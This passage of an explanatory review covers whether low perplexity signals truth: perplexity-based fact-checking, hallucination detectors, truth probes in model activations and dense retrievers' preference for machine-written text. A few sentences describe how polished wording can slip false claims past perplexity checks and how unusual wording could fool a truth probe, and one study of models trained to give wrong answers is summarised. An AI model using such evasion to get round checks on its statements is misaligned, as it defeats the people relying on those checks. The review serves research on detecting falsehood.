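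The 2021 paper used PolitiFact's written justifications as evidence for the political claims, but its method still fell short of the baseline. A version of GPT-2 with thirteen times as many parameters did no better on these claims (72.8%), though it raised accuracy on FEVER to 73.7%.

The method's advantage was that it needed few labels. With 50 examples, ordinary classifiers based on BERT and similar models scored between 49% and 52% on FEVER. But with about 10,000 labelled political claims, one such classifier reached 80.3% on the political test in the 2020 paper, ahead of both perplexity and the constant guess.

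Lee and colleagues also suggest a less demanding use, sorting claims so that human fact-checkers see the least predictable ones first. On both pandemic test sets, more than 80% of the claims at the top of the list were unsupported, for every list length they tried. A random order would give about 59% for the scientific claims, so sorting them could save a good deal of time. The gain might be small for the political claims, where a random order would give about 77%.

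### What the evidence contributes

The 2021 paper repeats its tests without the evidence, using the largest GPT-2 and 50 labelled examples. On FEVER, accuracy falls from 73.7% to 56.7%, not far above chance. On the scientific claims, it falls only from 78.2% to 73.4%. GPT-2 had never read anything about COVID-19, so it must have relied on general medical knowledge or on wording. Wording probably played a part, since many of the true claims read like advice from a health agency, while the false ones include treatments with goose fat and mustard patches.

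When the evidence affects the score, the score measures how well a claim continues from that evidence. People have already decided to trust the evidence, whether by choosing scholarly articles or by relying on PolitiFact's journalists, and the calculation doesn't test that decision. If the evidence were false, claims that agreed with it would tend to get low perplexity, just as true claims do when the evidence is sound.

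The 2020 results depended on this outside judgement. Filtering the evidence raised macro-F1 from 56.3% to 69.8% on the scientific claims and from 50.6% to 58.9% on the political ones, although accuracy changed by less than a point. In one case, the filter removed a sentence reporting that thousands of people had shared a Facebook post about the virus reaching Mississippi. The sentence that replaced it stated that Mississippi had no confirmed cases. The researchers' rules, rather than the model, determined which sentence counted as evidence. A method built this way can compare a claim with a source but can't be used to decide which of two sources to believe.

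### Surprising truths and familiar falsehoods

The argument works only if true claims resemble the evidence and false claims don't. Both conditions can fail, as claims in the 2020 paper show.

"Sunlight actually can kill the novel COVID-19" had a perplexity of 385.0, the second highest of the 27 claims that Lee and colleagues list. They labelled false every claim that health authorities could not verify at the time, including this one. Sunlight does inactivate the virus on surfaces, though it doesn't protect or cure people, so the claim is closer to the truth than one would guess from its score. One would expect a high perplexity for a false claim, but also for a true claim that the evidence doesn't yet contain, as is often the case with new scientific findings.

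A false claim can also have low perplexity if it used to be true. A claim beginning "Currently, there is no vaccine" had a perplexity of 8.4. It was true in the spring of 2020 and false by the end of the year, but a model trained on the same articles would still give it a low perplexity.

Common falsehoods pose a harder problem because reliable sources discuss them to deny them. The researchers' error analysis includes the claim that ibuprofen worsens the symptoms of COVID-19. The most relevant evidence they found was a sentence stating that there was "no current evidence indicating that ibuprofen worsens the clinical course of COVID-19". This refutes the claim but makes it more predictable, because it contains nearly all of the claim's words in the same order. A search will find more such sentences for misconceptions that experts correct more often.

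The 2021 paper tests negation by adding the opposite of each scientific claim, with the label swapped and the evidence unchanged. Perplexity differed by 122 on average between a claim and its opposite, so GPT-2 was sensitive to the change. But with two labelled examples, the accuracy of the threshold's verdicts fell from 66.8% to 53.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Awkward wording also causes mistakes. The 2020 method gave an extremely high perplexity to a true claim about a company with links to the Kushner family, apparently because the company's name was misspelled and the claim ended with a sarcastic aside. "Avoid touching eyes, nose and mouth help prevent COVID-19" is sound advice with poor grammar, and its score of 26.5 is above every threshold the researchers used for scientific claims. They suggest that future work separate perplexity as a sign of falseness from perplexity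 as a measure of sentence quality.

Improving a false claim's style can help it pass a fact-checker of this kind by lowering its perplexity. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measures how GPT-2's perplexity changes when newer models rewrite personal narratives. GPT-5.4 lowered the average from 22.8 to 17.7, Claude Sonnet to 20.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.8. The narratives were longer than a typical claim and had no evidence before them, so the size of the effect could be quite different in fact-checking. Still, the rewriting models didn't need access to GPT-2's scores to lower the perplexity.

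Scoring each claim with and without the evidence and using the difference would partly correct for the influence of style. Srey and colleagues do something similar with two framings. This would not solve the ibuprofen problem, because the refutation also makes the claim more predictable.

Another option is to ask a model for a verdict and use the probability of that verdict instead of the probability of the claim. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested five inexpensive models designed or adapted for this, along with OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two labels, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The best inexpensive model and gpt-6-sol both scored 82.7% at finding statements that conflicted with a supplied source or lacked support in it. They scored 78.9% and 81.6%,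 respectively, at finding factual errors without a source.

These tests use different material, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2. The models' verdicts were also overconfident, and models with equal scores could make opposite kinds of errors. On the task with a source, the best inexpensive model missed 31.5% of the bad responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Comparing a response with a supplied source also doesn't test whether the source is correct.

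### Perplexity and accuracy in generated text

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* compares ordinary training with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single document has much influence on the model. It finds no correlation between perplexity and FactScore. This counts against the idea that false text is less predictable in general, which the title *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* suggests, although that paper's method is narrower.

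The researchers trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 231 articles on scientific topics, all created after the cutoff for GPT-J's original training data. The model was then given titles and wrote an article for each. FactScore divided each generated article into short claims, about nine on average, and used another model to check them against the real Wikipedia article.

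The average FactScore on the scientific topics was 56.1% with ordinary training. It was 53.6% with the weaker setting of differential privacy, even though perplexity was often lower.

One reason for the lack of correlation may be that the models chose mostly high-probability words. Their mistakes would then be about as predictable as their accurate statements, and the two would have similar perplexity.

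The result is limited because it is a side finding from a privacy study, GPT-J is small and dated, and FactScore's checks agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human annotators. The researchers also measured perplexity without placing evidence before the texts, so the experiment doesn't test the method that Lee and colleagues proposed.

### Token probabilities as a check on a model's own answers

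Token probabilities are more useful for detecting a model's own mistakes when it answers short questions. The calculation is the same, but here it measures the model's confidence in its answer. A model that spreads its probability over several dates when asked when a battle took place probably hasn't learned the date.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 error detectors, including perplexity, on 17 datasets. On question answering, perplexity's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 across four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On summaries of news articles, it was only 0.54 to 0.64. A more elaborate method that samples several answers and groups them by meaning did worse than perplexity on question answering with all four models. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar spread for two older models, from 0.50 on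 one set of questions to 0.78 on a set of arithmetic problems.

The average for question answering hides the contrast that matters most here. TriviaQA consists of ordinary trivia questions, while TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions. These are the AUCs that Li and colleagues report for two of the models:

| Model | Perplexity on TriviaQA | Perplexity on TruthfulQA | Model's own true/false verdict on TruthfulQA |
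| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A wrong answer to a trivia question is often one of many possible guesses, and the model's probability is spread among them. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA may be one the model has read many times, so it can be as probable as a right one. This fits Krestnikov's finding that training was effective against scattered errors but not consistent ones. Asking the models whether their answers were true didn't help much either.

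Wording, length and tokenization also affect this use of perplexity. *CHORD* (2026) includes it as one of its baselines, so it always computes the score with the model that wrote the answer.

Confident errors are also fairly common when a model has the right information. *HACK* (2025) examines wrong answers to questions that models had shown they could answer. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Any confidence threshold strict enough to catch such errors would also reject many correct answers.

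Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured*, looked for persistent errors by asking two models each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error counted as persistent and confident if no version produced the right answer or any expression of doubt. Adding one instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know" cut such errors from 36% to 4% of the questions that the models had originally got wrong.

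The errors that remained were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of them, compared with 34.2% of errors when the models had no option to admit ignorance. The detectors used the wording of answers, disagreement between repeated answers, or the model's internal state, so the result isn't limited to token probabilities. But all of them look for signs of uncertainty, and they gave their highest scores to answers that openly expressed it. Among the kinds of uncertainty that Kim and colleagues compared, signals from the model's internal state were the best at finding persistent confident errors.

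## Signals of truth inside models when the wording is unfamiliar

A fact-checker based on perplexity uses only the probabilities that a model gives to a claim's words. To compute them, the model produces thousands of intermediate numbers for every token, and these may contain information about whether the claim is true. Researchers report that models carry a signal of truth that likelihood can't explain, but also that this signal becomes harder to read as a statement's wording becomes less predictable. These two results seem to conflict.

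### How researchers read truth from activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with eight billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these numbers. For truth, they proceed as follows:

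1. They collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. They run the model on each statement and save the activations at one layer, usually for the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model.
4. They test it on statements that they left out of the training, preferably on a different subject.

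Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a particularly simple probe:

score(x) = (μ_true − μ_false) · x

Here μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the true and false training statements, and x is a new statement's activations minus the overall average. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score counts as "true".

A probe learns whatever separates the true statements from the false ones. If the true statements are also more predictable, a probe that detects likelihood will pass the test.

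*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation, based on artificial training data, for why a model trained only to predict text would represent truth. Each training example contains two facts that are either both correct or both corrupted, much as a real writer tends to be careful or careless throughout. A model that represents whether the first fact is correct can predict the second one better. The corruptions are random, so this doesn't explain how a model would learn to represent a consistent misconception as false.

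### Separating truth from probable text

Marks and Tegmark built datasets in which likelihood and truth point in opposite directions, mainly by adding the word "not". They then correlated each statement's truth with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, assigned to it:

| Dataset | A true example | Correlation between truth and log probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City locations | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | 0.85 |
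| Negated city locations | The city of Tokyo is not in Poland. | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". | 0.95 |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | −0.89 |

The negative correlations arise because "not" barely changes which word the model predicts next. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns France the highest probability of any country. A perplexity threshold would therefore work very well on the plain translations but do worse than guessing on the negated ones.

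They also trained probes on a control dataset of 10,000 passages with no factual claims, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes learned to recognise probable text. They were accurate on the plain translations but did worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false.

Probes trained on city locations together with their negations did much better. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares their published accuracy with that of classifiers that use only a statement's words and letter sequences. On negated translations, the probes were right 96% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and 99% for the 70-billion one, while the wording classifier was right 50% of the time. A probe that tracked likelihood should have got most of these statements wrong, so this is good evidence that the models represent something other than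 likelihood.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, found that probes had a smaller advantage on more varied material. They trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on kinds of task not included in those datasets. For a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the better of two probes was right 70% of the time, compared with 65% for asking the model for a verdict and 61% for a threshold on the answer's probability.

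Probe results depend heavily on the training data. A probe that Liu and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA scored 82% on that dataset but averaged 54% on others, where guessing gives 50%. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements about city locations that contained no negations, and with the largest model it scored only 37% on the negated versions. They suggest that such a probe may detect how closely a city and a country are associated, which matches truth in the original statements but not in the negated ones.

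The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes at layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain statements but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUC near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction in the newer Qwen3-32B reached an AUC of 1.0 on plain statements and on negated ones.

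Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the signal. They had LLaMA-2 label Spanish translations as true or false and shifted its activations along the probe's direction as it read them. With the 13-billion-parameter model and the probe trained on cities and their negations, this moved the labels of false statements 85% of the way to those of true ones, and the labels of true statements 97% of the way in the other direction. The direction learned from merely probable text moved them 70% and 54% of the way, respectively. Since truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on these translations, this is much weaker evidence for a separate signal than the tests on negated statements.

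A signal that differs from likelihood may still not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, so they could not distinguish what is true from what most people believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence that models represent the two differently. It describes a second probe, trained to separate claims that people believed in a past era from other false claims. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, which means that the two were almost unrelated. The paper still warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

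### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller and colleagues asked what happens to the signal when a statement keeps its meaning but loses its usual form. They worked with ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and altered four datasets in several ways:

- They added one to five random typing errors per statement.
- They inserted stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters.
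- They rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").
- They translated the statements into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated them, which swaps true and false.

For each version, they measured the average perplexity and how well three methods separated true statements from false ones. The methods were a linear probe, a small neural network probe, and P(True), in which the model is given six examples and then judges the statement. They analysed more than 2,000 probes in total.

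On the original True-False dataset, which consists of short statements on six topics, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC then fell as perplexity rose. The researchers summarise the decline by fitting a straight line to the versions of each dataset, so a more negative slope means a faster loss. These are the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | P(True) |
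| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-False (short statements) | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.42 | −0.46 | −1.25 |
| OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) | −0.87 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | −1.89 | −1.76 | −1.95 |

The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions the model answered correctly in the standard format as for all questions. A correct answer in that format therefore didn't mean that the signal would persist when the wording changed.

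Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a stand-in for how unfamiliar a text is. They checked this with OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often six-token sequences from each version of a dataset appeared in the training data. Versions with higher counts had lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69. This supports the link between predictability and exposure, but the calculation compares only about a dozen versions of one dataset and leaves about half of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't show that the more predictable of two individual statements appeared more often in the training data. When the researchers replaced perplexity with the counts, separation again got worse as the text became less familiar.

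Negation and translation don't fit the simple pattern. Negation left perplexity unchanged, and both probes separated negated statements as well as the originals, though P(True) did worse. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for every version instead of reusing the old one, so this result is compatible with the failures on negated statements described above. Translation also left perplexity about the same but reduced the AUC more than that would predict, so perplexity can't be the only thing that determines whether truth is readable. Mistakes in the machine translations may account for part of the drop.

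### What the slopes measure

The paper calls its slopes standardised, but their scale is unclear. With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1, whereas the slope for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU is −5.30. The slopes do show how much AUC falls relative to the rise in perplexity. If the same typos raise one model's perplexity less than another's, that model gets a steeper slope for the same loss of AUC.

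This makes the comparison of models hard to interpret. On the True-False data, the neural-network probe had a slope of −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, −0.43 for the 8B version and −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. By this measure, the largest model appears the most brittle. P(True) reverses the order of the two Llama models, with slopes of −0.37 for the 70B version and −0.64 for the 8B one. The 70B model's perplexities are the same in both calculations, so its probes degraded much more than its P(True) judgments did.

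The choice of layers may explain part of this difference. Haller and colleagues tried six layers, picked the one that worked best on the original text and used it for every altered version. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, they tried none between the 28th and the eighth from the end. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable at later layers when a statement takes more steps to check. If the same applies to garbled or rearranged text, a probe at a fixed layer will overestimate how much the model has lost.

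A slope can also be flat because the AUC started low and could not fall much further. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at 0.59. The same problem affects their surprising finding that less predictable subjects sometimes have flatter slopes. Electrical engineering had a high perplexity and a slope of only −0.20, but its AUC started at 0.64. Marketing and high-school world history are easier to compare because they started at 0.91 and 0.83. Their slopes were −0.79 and −2.04, so subjects do seem to differ, although the history questions were also about nine times as long as the marketing questions.

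Altering a statement may also remove information that anyone would need to judge it. Five typing errors in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable. Garg shows this problem in small models trained to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. When the data became noisier, the probe's score (the share of variance it explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score possible from the data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of what was available. Haller and colleagues don't report how well a person could still judge their altered statements. But lost information can't explain everything, because Yoda's word order keeps nearly all of a sentence's words and the AUC still fell in line with perplexity.

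### Unusual truths and polished falsehoods

The findings of Marks and Tegmark and of Haller and colleagues are compatible because a truth signal can be distinct from likelihood and still be readable only in familiar kinds of text. If the signal were likelihood, predictable statements would score as true and unpredictable ones as false, but the negated translations show that this isn't so. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements get more similar scores when both have unfamiliar wording.

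The signal is therefore less informative for a true report in unusual prose, but it does not necessarily point to "false". If the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.70, for example, the probe would rank true statements above false ones less often, but the scores as a group may have gone up or down. A perplexity threshold, by contrast, would push every true report in unusual prose towards "false".

An engineer would probably train one probe on ordinary sentences and apply it to every style, which is riskier than retraining it for each one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements in a chat format, but all its scores shifted. A fixed cutoff could then misjudge many statements even though the probe still ranked them well.

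Rewording can also reduce the ranking to near chance. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studies models trained to give wrong answers. A direction in the models' activations that separated these answers from honest ones had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. This kind of falsehood is artificial, but the paraphrases were much milder changes than Haller and colleagues' typos.

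If the model has learned the relevant fact, a probe should catch a false report in standard prose more easily than a perplexity threshold would. The probe's signal is clearest in standard wording, and polishing a text doesn't in itself make it score as true. Someone who wanted to deceive a probe might do better with odd wording, which makes true and false statements harder to separate. If the falsehood is a popular misconception, the probe may reflect the popular belief.

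These inferences go beyond the experiments, which used single statements or short question-and-answer pairs rather than whole reports. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural and that they had no reliable way to produce unusual paraphrases with the same meaning. Dialect, specialist prose and the writing of language learners therefore remain untested. None of the experiments tested whether a model relies on this signal when deciding which of two documents to believe.

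### Claims that are neither true nor false

A report can also be unfamiliar because of what it describes. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tests 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about places, medicines and words that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." It labels these statements "neither", since a model can't have learned whether they are true.

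Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labeled invented statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allowed for uncertainty with a calibration method that returns every label it can't rule out, and they counted a result as confident only when exactly one label remained. These probes also confidently labeled words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence contained a claim.

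A probe trained on all three categories did better and transferred better to other subjects. It also showed that the models represent "true" and "false" as nearly independent directions rather than exact opposites. The two directions had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean they lie on a single line and 2 would mean they are entirely independent. A low score for truth may therefore mean only that the model has no relevant knowledge, so it is not the same as evidence of falsehood.

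The meaning of the "neither" signal is less clear. The invented names are deliberately strange, so the probe may partly detect strange names rather than missing knowledge. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which builds its statements in a similar way, describes those statements as intentionally unfamiliar and does not claim to prove they are absent from the training data.

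*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compares invented statements with statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Like a claim about Staakess, this is not a fact about the real world, but it probably appeared in the models' training data. The researchers put 100 invented or fictional statements before a true one and asked 21 models whether the true statement was correct. After statements about invented places, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true city statements it had previously accepted. The share was 27% after statements about fictional places, and 17% when those statements were accurate within their stories.

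The researchers also retrained probes with the invented or fictional statements relabelled as true. Fewer than 2% of the city statements that the probes had earlier classified as true lost that classification. Adding 100 sentences to a prompt is a different intervention from changing labels in a probe's training data, so the two percentages don't measure the same kind of stability. But they show that a model's stated verdict on a familiar fact can change because of unfamiliar claims in the same prompt, even irrelevant ones.

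## Search models that favour predictable documents

A retriever ranks documents by relevance, not credibility, and a page falsely claiming that camels store water in their humps is highly relevant to a question about humps. In retrieval-augmented generation, the ranking determines which sources the language model receives, so a retriever's preference for predictable text can affect the answer. Many retrievers rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. Researchers disagree about whether low perplexity (high predictability) is the reason.

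### How a dense retriever scores documents

Older search engines match words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. A dense retriever instead uses a neural network, often one built from the language model BERT, to turn the query and each document into separate lists of numbers called embeddings, often 768 numbers long. The relevance score is usually the dot product of the two embeddings, the same calculation as in Marks and Tegmark's truth probe. A document's embedding is the same for every query, so any information it contains about writing style can affect the document's score whatever the user asks.

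Developers usually train a dense retriever on queries paired with relevant passages. Training raises the relevant passage's score relative to other passages, called negatives. The most common training set is MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. Some retrievers first go through an unsupervised stage, which needs no such labels. Contriever, for example, learns to match excerpts from the same document.

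### Human passages against machine rewrites

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, first measured this preference and named it source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite every text in two human-written collections, 5,183 scientific abstracts (SciFact) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), using the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". The researchers and their colleagues then compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in all the SciFact pairs and 98% of the NQ320K pairs.

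Both versions then went into one collection, and the retrievers ranked them together. The team scored each ranking twice, once counting only the human passages as correct and once counting only the rewrites, and compared the results:

Relative Δ = (H − M) / [(H + M) / 2] × 100%

H is the score for human passages and M is the score for machine rewrites, so H − M is negative when the rewrites ranked higher. When only first place counts, H is the percentage of queries for which a relevant human passage came first. For the retriever ANCE on SciFact, H was 15.3 and M was 24.7. Dividing the difference of −9.4 by the average of 20 gives −47.0%.

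All four dense retrievers favoured the rewrites on both collections. BM25 favoured the human text, by 23.9% on SciFact, perhaps because people also wrote the queries and used similar words. With rewrites by ChatGPT, BM25 no longer favoured the human text for first place. The bias towards rewrites was stronger in some re-rankers, which are slower models that reorder the initial results. The re-ranker monoT5 favoured the rewrites by 67.3% on SciFact.

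Dai and colleagues also found that the rewrites had lower log perplexity when measured with BERT. This measure is related to ordinary left-to-right perplexity, but BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides of it. They suggested that retrievers built on such models match predictable text more easily.

### The case for perplexity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *Perplexity-Trap* that low perplexity causes the higher scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, so rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and ANCE gave these rewrites higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on each of three collections, and two other retrievers gave similar results.

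These correlations use the averages for each temperature. Averaging removes the differences between individual passages, so even a slight effect can produce a correlation close to −1. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) calculated the correlation over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents and found values between −0.021 and −0.033 for five retrievers. The two results are compatible. Most documents differ in how well they match the query, which should matter far more than their style, but a small advantage can change which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher.

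Rewriting at a different temperature may also change a passage's meaning slightly. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their graph, a document's meaning affects both its perplexity and its true relevance, and both of these affect the retriever's score. A plain correlation between perplexity and score would mix the two routes. To separate them, the team used a two-stage regression based on whether a person or a machine wrote each text:

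1. They predicted each document's perplexity from its source alone. On DL19, a set of web search queries, the rewrites' log perplexity was about 0.44 lower than that of the human passages.
2. They predicted the relevance score from the perplexity estimated in the first step. The slope of this line, β₂, is their estimate of how much perplexity affects the score.

They did this for six retrievers on three collections. Ten of the 18 slopes were statistically significant, and all ten were negative, as the explanation requires. Five were on DL19, four on the biomedical collection TREC-COVID and only one on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific articles. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as relatively weak.

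They also offer a mathematical reason for it. BERT's original training reduces a loss L₁, which is the log perplexity of a text. Retrieval training reduces a loss L₂, which is the relevance score with its sign reversed. The gradient of a loss shows how it responds to small changes in the document's embedding. Under certain conditions, the two gradients are related by

∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gradients then agree in sign everywhere, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that a change that makes a document more predictable also tends to raise its relevance score.

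The proof depends on demanding conditions. A relevant document's averaged embedding must point in the same direction as the query's, the weights that turn embeddings back into words must have a special form, and retrieval training must not disturb the link between embeddings and words. The proof also replaces a standard step in the network with a simpler one. It implies that retrievers that predict words better should also rank documents better and show more source bias. The team found the expected link between word prediction and ranking quality in its retrievers, except in Contriever.

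### What the regression assumes

Because a text has only two possible sources here, the two-stage regression amounts to a single division:

β₂ = (average score of rewrites − average score of human passages) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of human passages)

For example, one estimate for the retriever TAS-B on DL19 was −0.81. The perplexity difference was −0.44, so the rewrites scored about 0.36 higher on average. The numerator of the formula includes every effect of rewriting on the score, and the method attributes all of them to perplexity. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the source of a text can affect its score only through perplexity.

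However, Huang and colleagues found that machine rewrites were also usually shorter than the originals, by up to 19%, and used slightly rarer words. To test the effect of length, they had another model produce rewrites longer than the originals. They measured bias as the human share of the top five places minus the machine share, giving higher places more weight, so −1 would mean that machine text took all five. TAS-B's bias on MS MARCO shrank from −0.121 to −0.042, and coCondenser's went from −0.020 to +0.032. Most supervised retrievers still favoured the rewrites on most collections, so length can't explain the whole bias. It probably explains some of it, though the second model's rewrites may have differed in other ways too. If length matters in its own right, the regression attributes its effect to perplexity.

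On TREC-COVID, the regression slopes for RoBERTa and ANCE were positive, though not significant. Since the rewrites had lower perplexity, a positive slope means that their average score was slightly lower than that of the human passages. Yet both retrievers strongly favoured the rewrites in the top three places, by 48.1% and 33.6%. TREC-COVID has hundreds of relevant documents per query, so the few at the top may be unlike the average, which would make a slope based on averages a poor guide to the part of the ranking that users and language models see.

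### Correcting the ranking for perplexity

Wang and colleagues used their estimate to correct the scores, without retraining the retriever:

corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity

As β₂ is usually negative, this adds points to less predictable documents. The team estimated β₂ for each retriever from 128 pairs of human and machine passages from DL19's training data, then reordered the top ten results on all three collections. These are the averages over the six retrievers. Ranking quality is NDCG, a score out of 100 that rewards relevant documents near the top, here in the first three places:

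| Collection | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | Quality before | Quality after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DL19 (web search) | −28.5% | +6.6% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical) | −54.1% | −24.2% | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific articles) | −8.4% | +19.0% | 12.8 | 12.3 |

The correction worked well on the collection used for the estimate, except that it overshot for ANCE, moving the bias from −21.0% to +35.0%. It removed about half the bias on TREC-COVID. On SCIDOCS, it replaced a small preference for machine text with a larger one for human text, probably because the slope from web search was too steep. Average quality changed little, but BERT's fell by nearly eight points on TREC-COVID.

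Wang and colleagues regard the reduction in bias as further support for their explanation. The support is weak because the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals, so any penalty on predictable text would lower their ranking, whatever had made them rank higher. The correction also penalises clear, conventional passages written by people.

Other corrections target the source more directly. Dai and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever a rewrite scored higher than its original, and a large enough penalty reversed the bias. Huang and colleagues averaged the differences between the embeddings of rewrites and originals, then removed the component along this direction from every document's embedding. Across five retrievers and five collections, this left 51.2% of the original bias, compared with 64.5% for their implementation of the perplexity correction. The direction presumably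 captures differences between human and machine text that perplexity misses.

### How training changes the preference

The retrievers in the early experiments had nearly all gone through supervised training on MS MARCO. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, asked whether the preference was there before that training. They tested unsupervised versions of four retrievers on the collections from the 2023 study, then tested them again after MS MARCO training. The table gives Relative Δ at first place:

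| Retriever | SciFact before | SciFact after | NQ320K before | NQ320K after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Before supervised training, the retrievers did not share a preference. E5 strongly favoured machine text on one collection and human text on the other. After training, seven of the eight results favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but only five of the eight results moved in that direction. The other three started with a very strong preference for machine text, which training weakened or slightly reversed.

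Some of the percentages also rest on few queries. After training, AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ ranked a relevant human abstract first for only 3.0% of SciFact's 300 queries and a relevant rewrite first for 6.7%, or about 9 and 20 queries. Before training, the figures were 21.7% and 24.3%, so the training badly damaged the retriever. Contriever gives better evidence because Xion and Nejdl used a public version that remained accurate. On SciFact, the number of queries for which it ranked a relevant human abstract first fell from about 83 to 72, while the number for relevant rewrites rose from about 68 to 93.

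Huang and colleagues confirmed the broad pattern on 14 collections. Five supervised retrievers favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, although not always significantly. Unsupervised retrievers and general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. After the team trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, most of these retrievers' results favoured machine text.

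Training on other collections can produce the opposite preference. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human-written version of NQ320K, its Relative Δ on that collection was +96.4%. When they trained it on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, it was −49.7%. The test passages were the same both times, and so was their perplexity according to BERT. A fixed preference for predictable text therefore can't explain the reversal, but a preference learned in training could, much as Unkelbach's participants learned to associate easy reading with either truth or falsehood.

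### Perplexity from the retriever's own side

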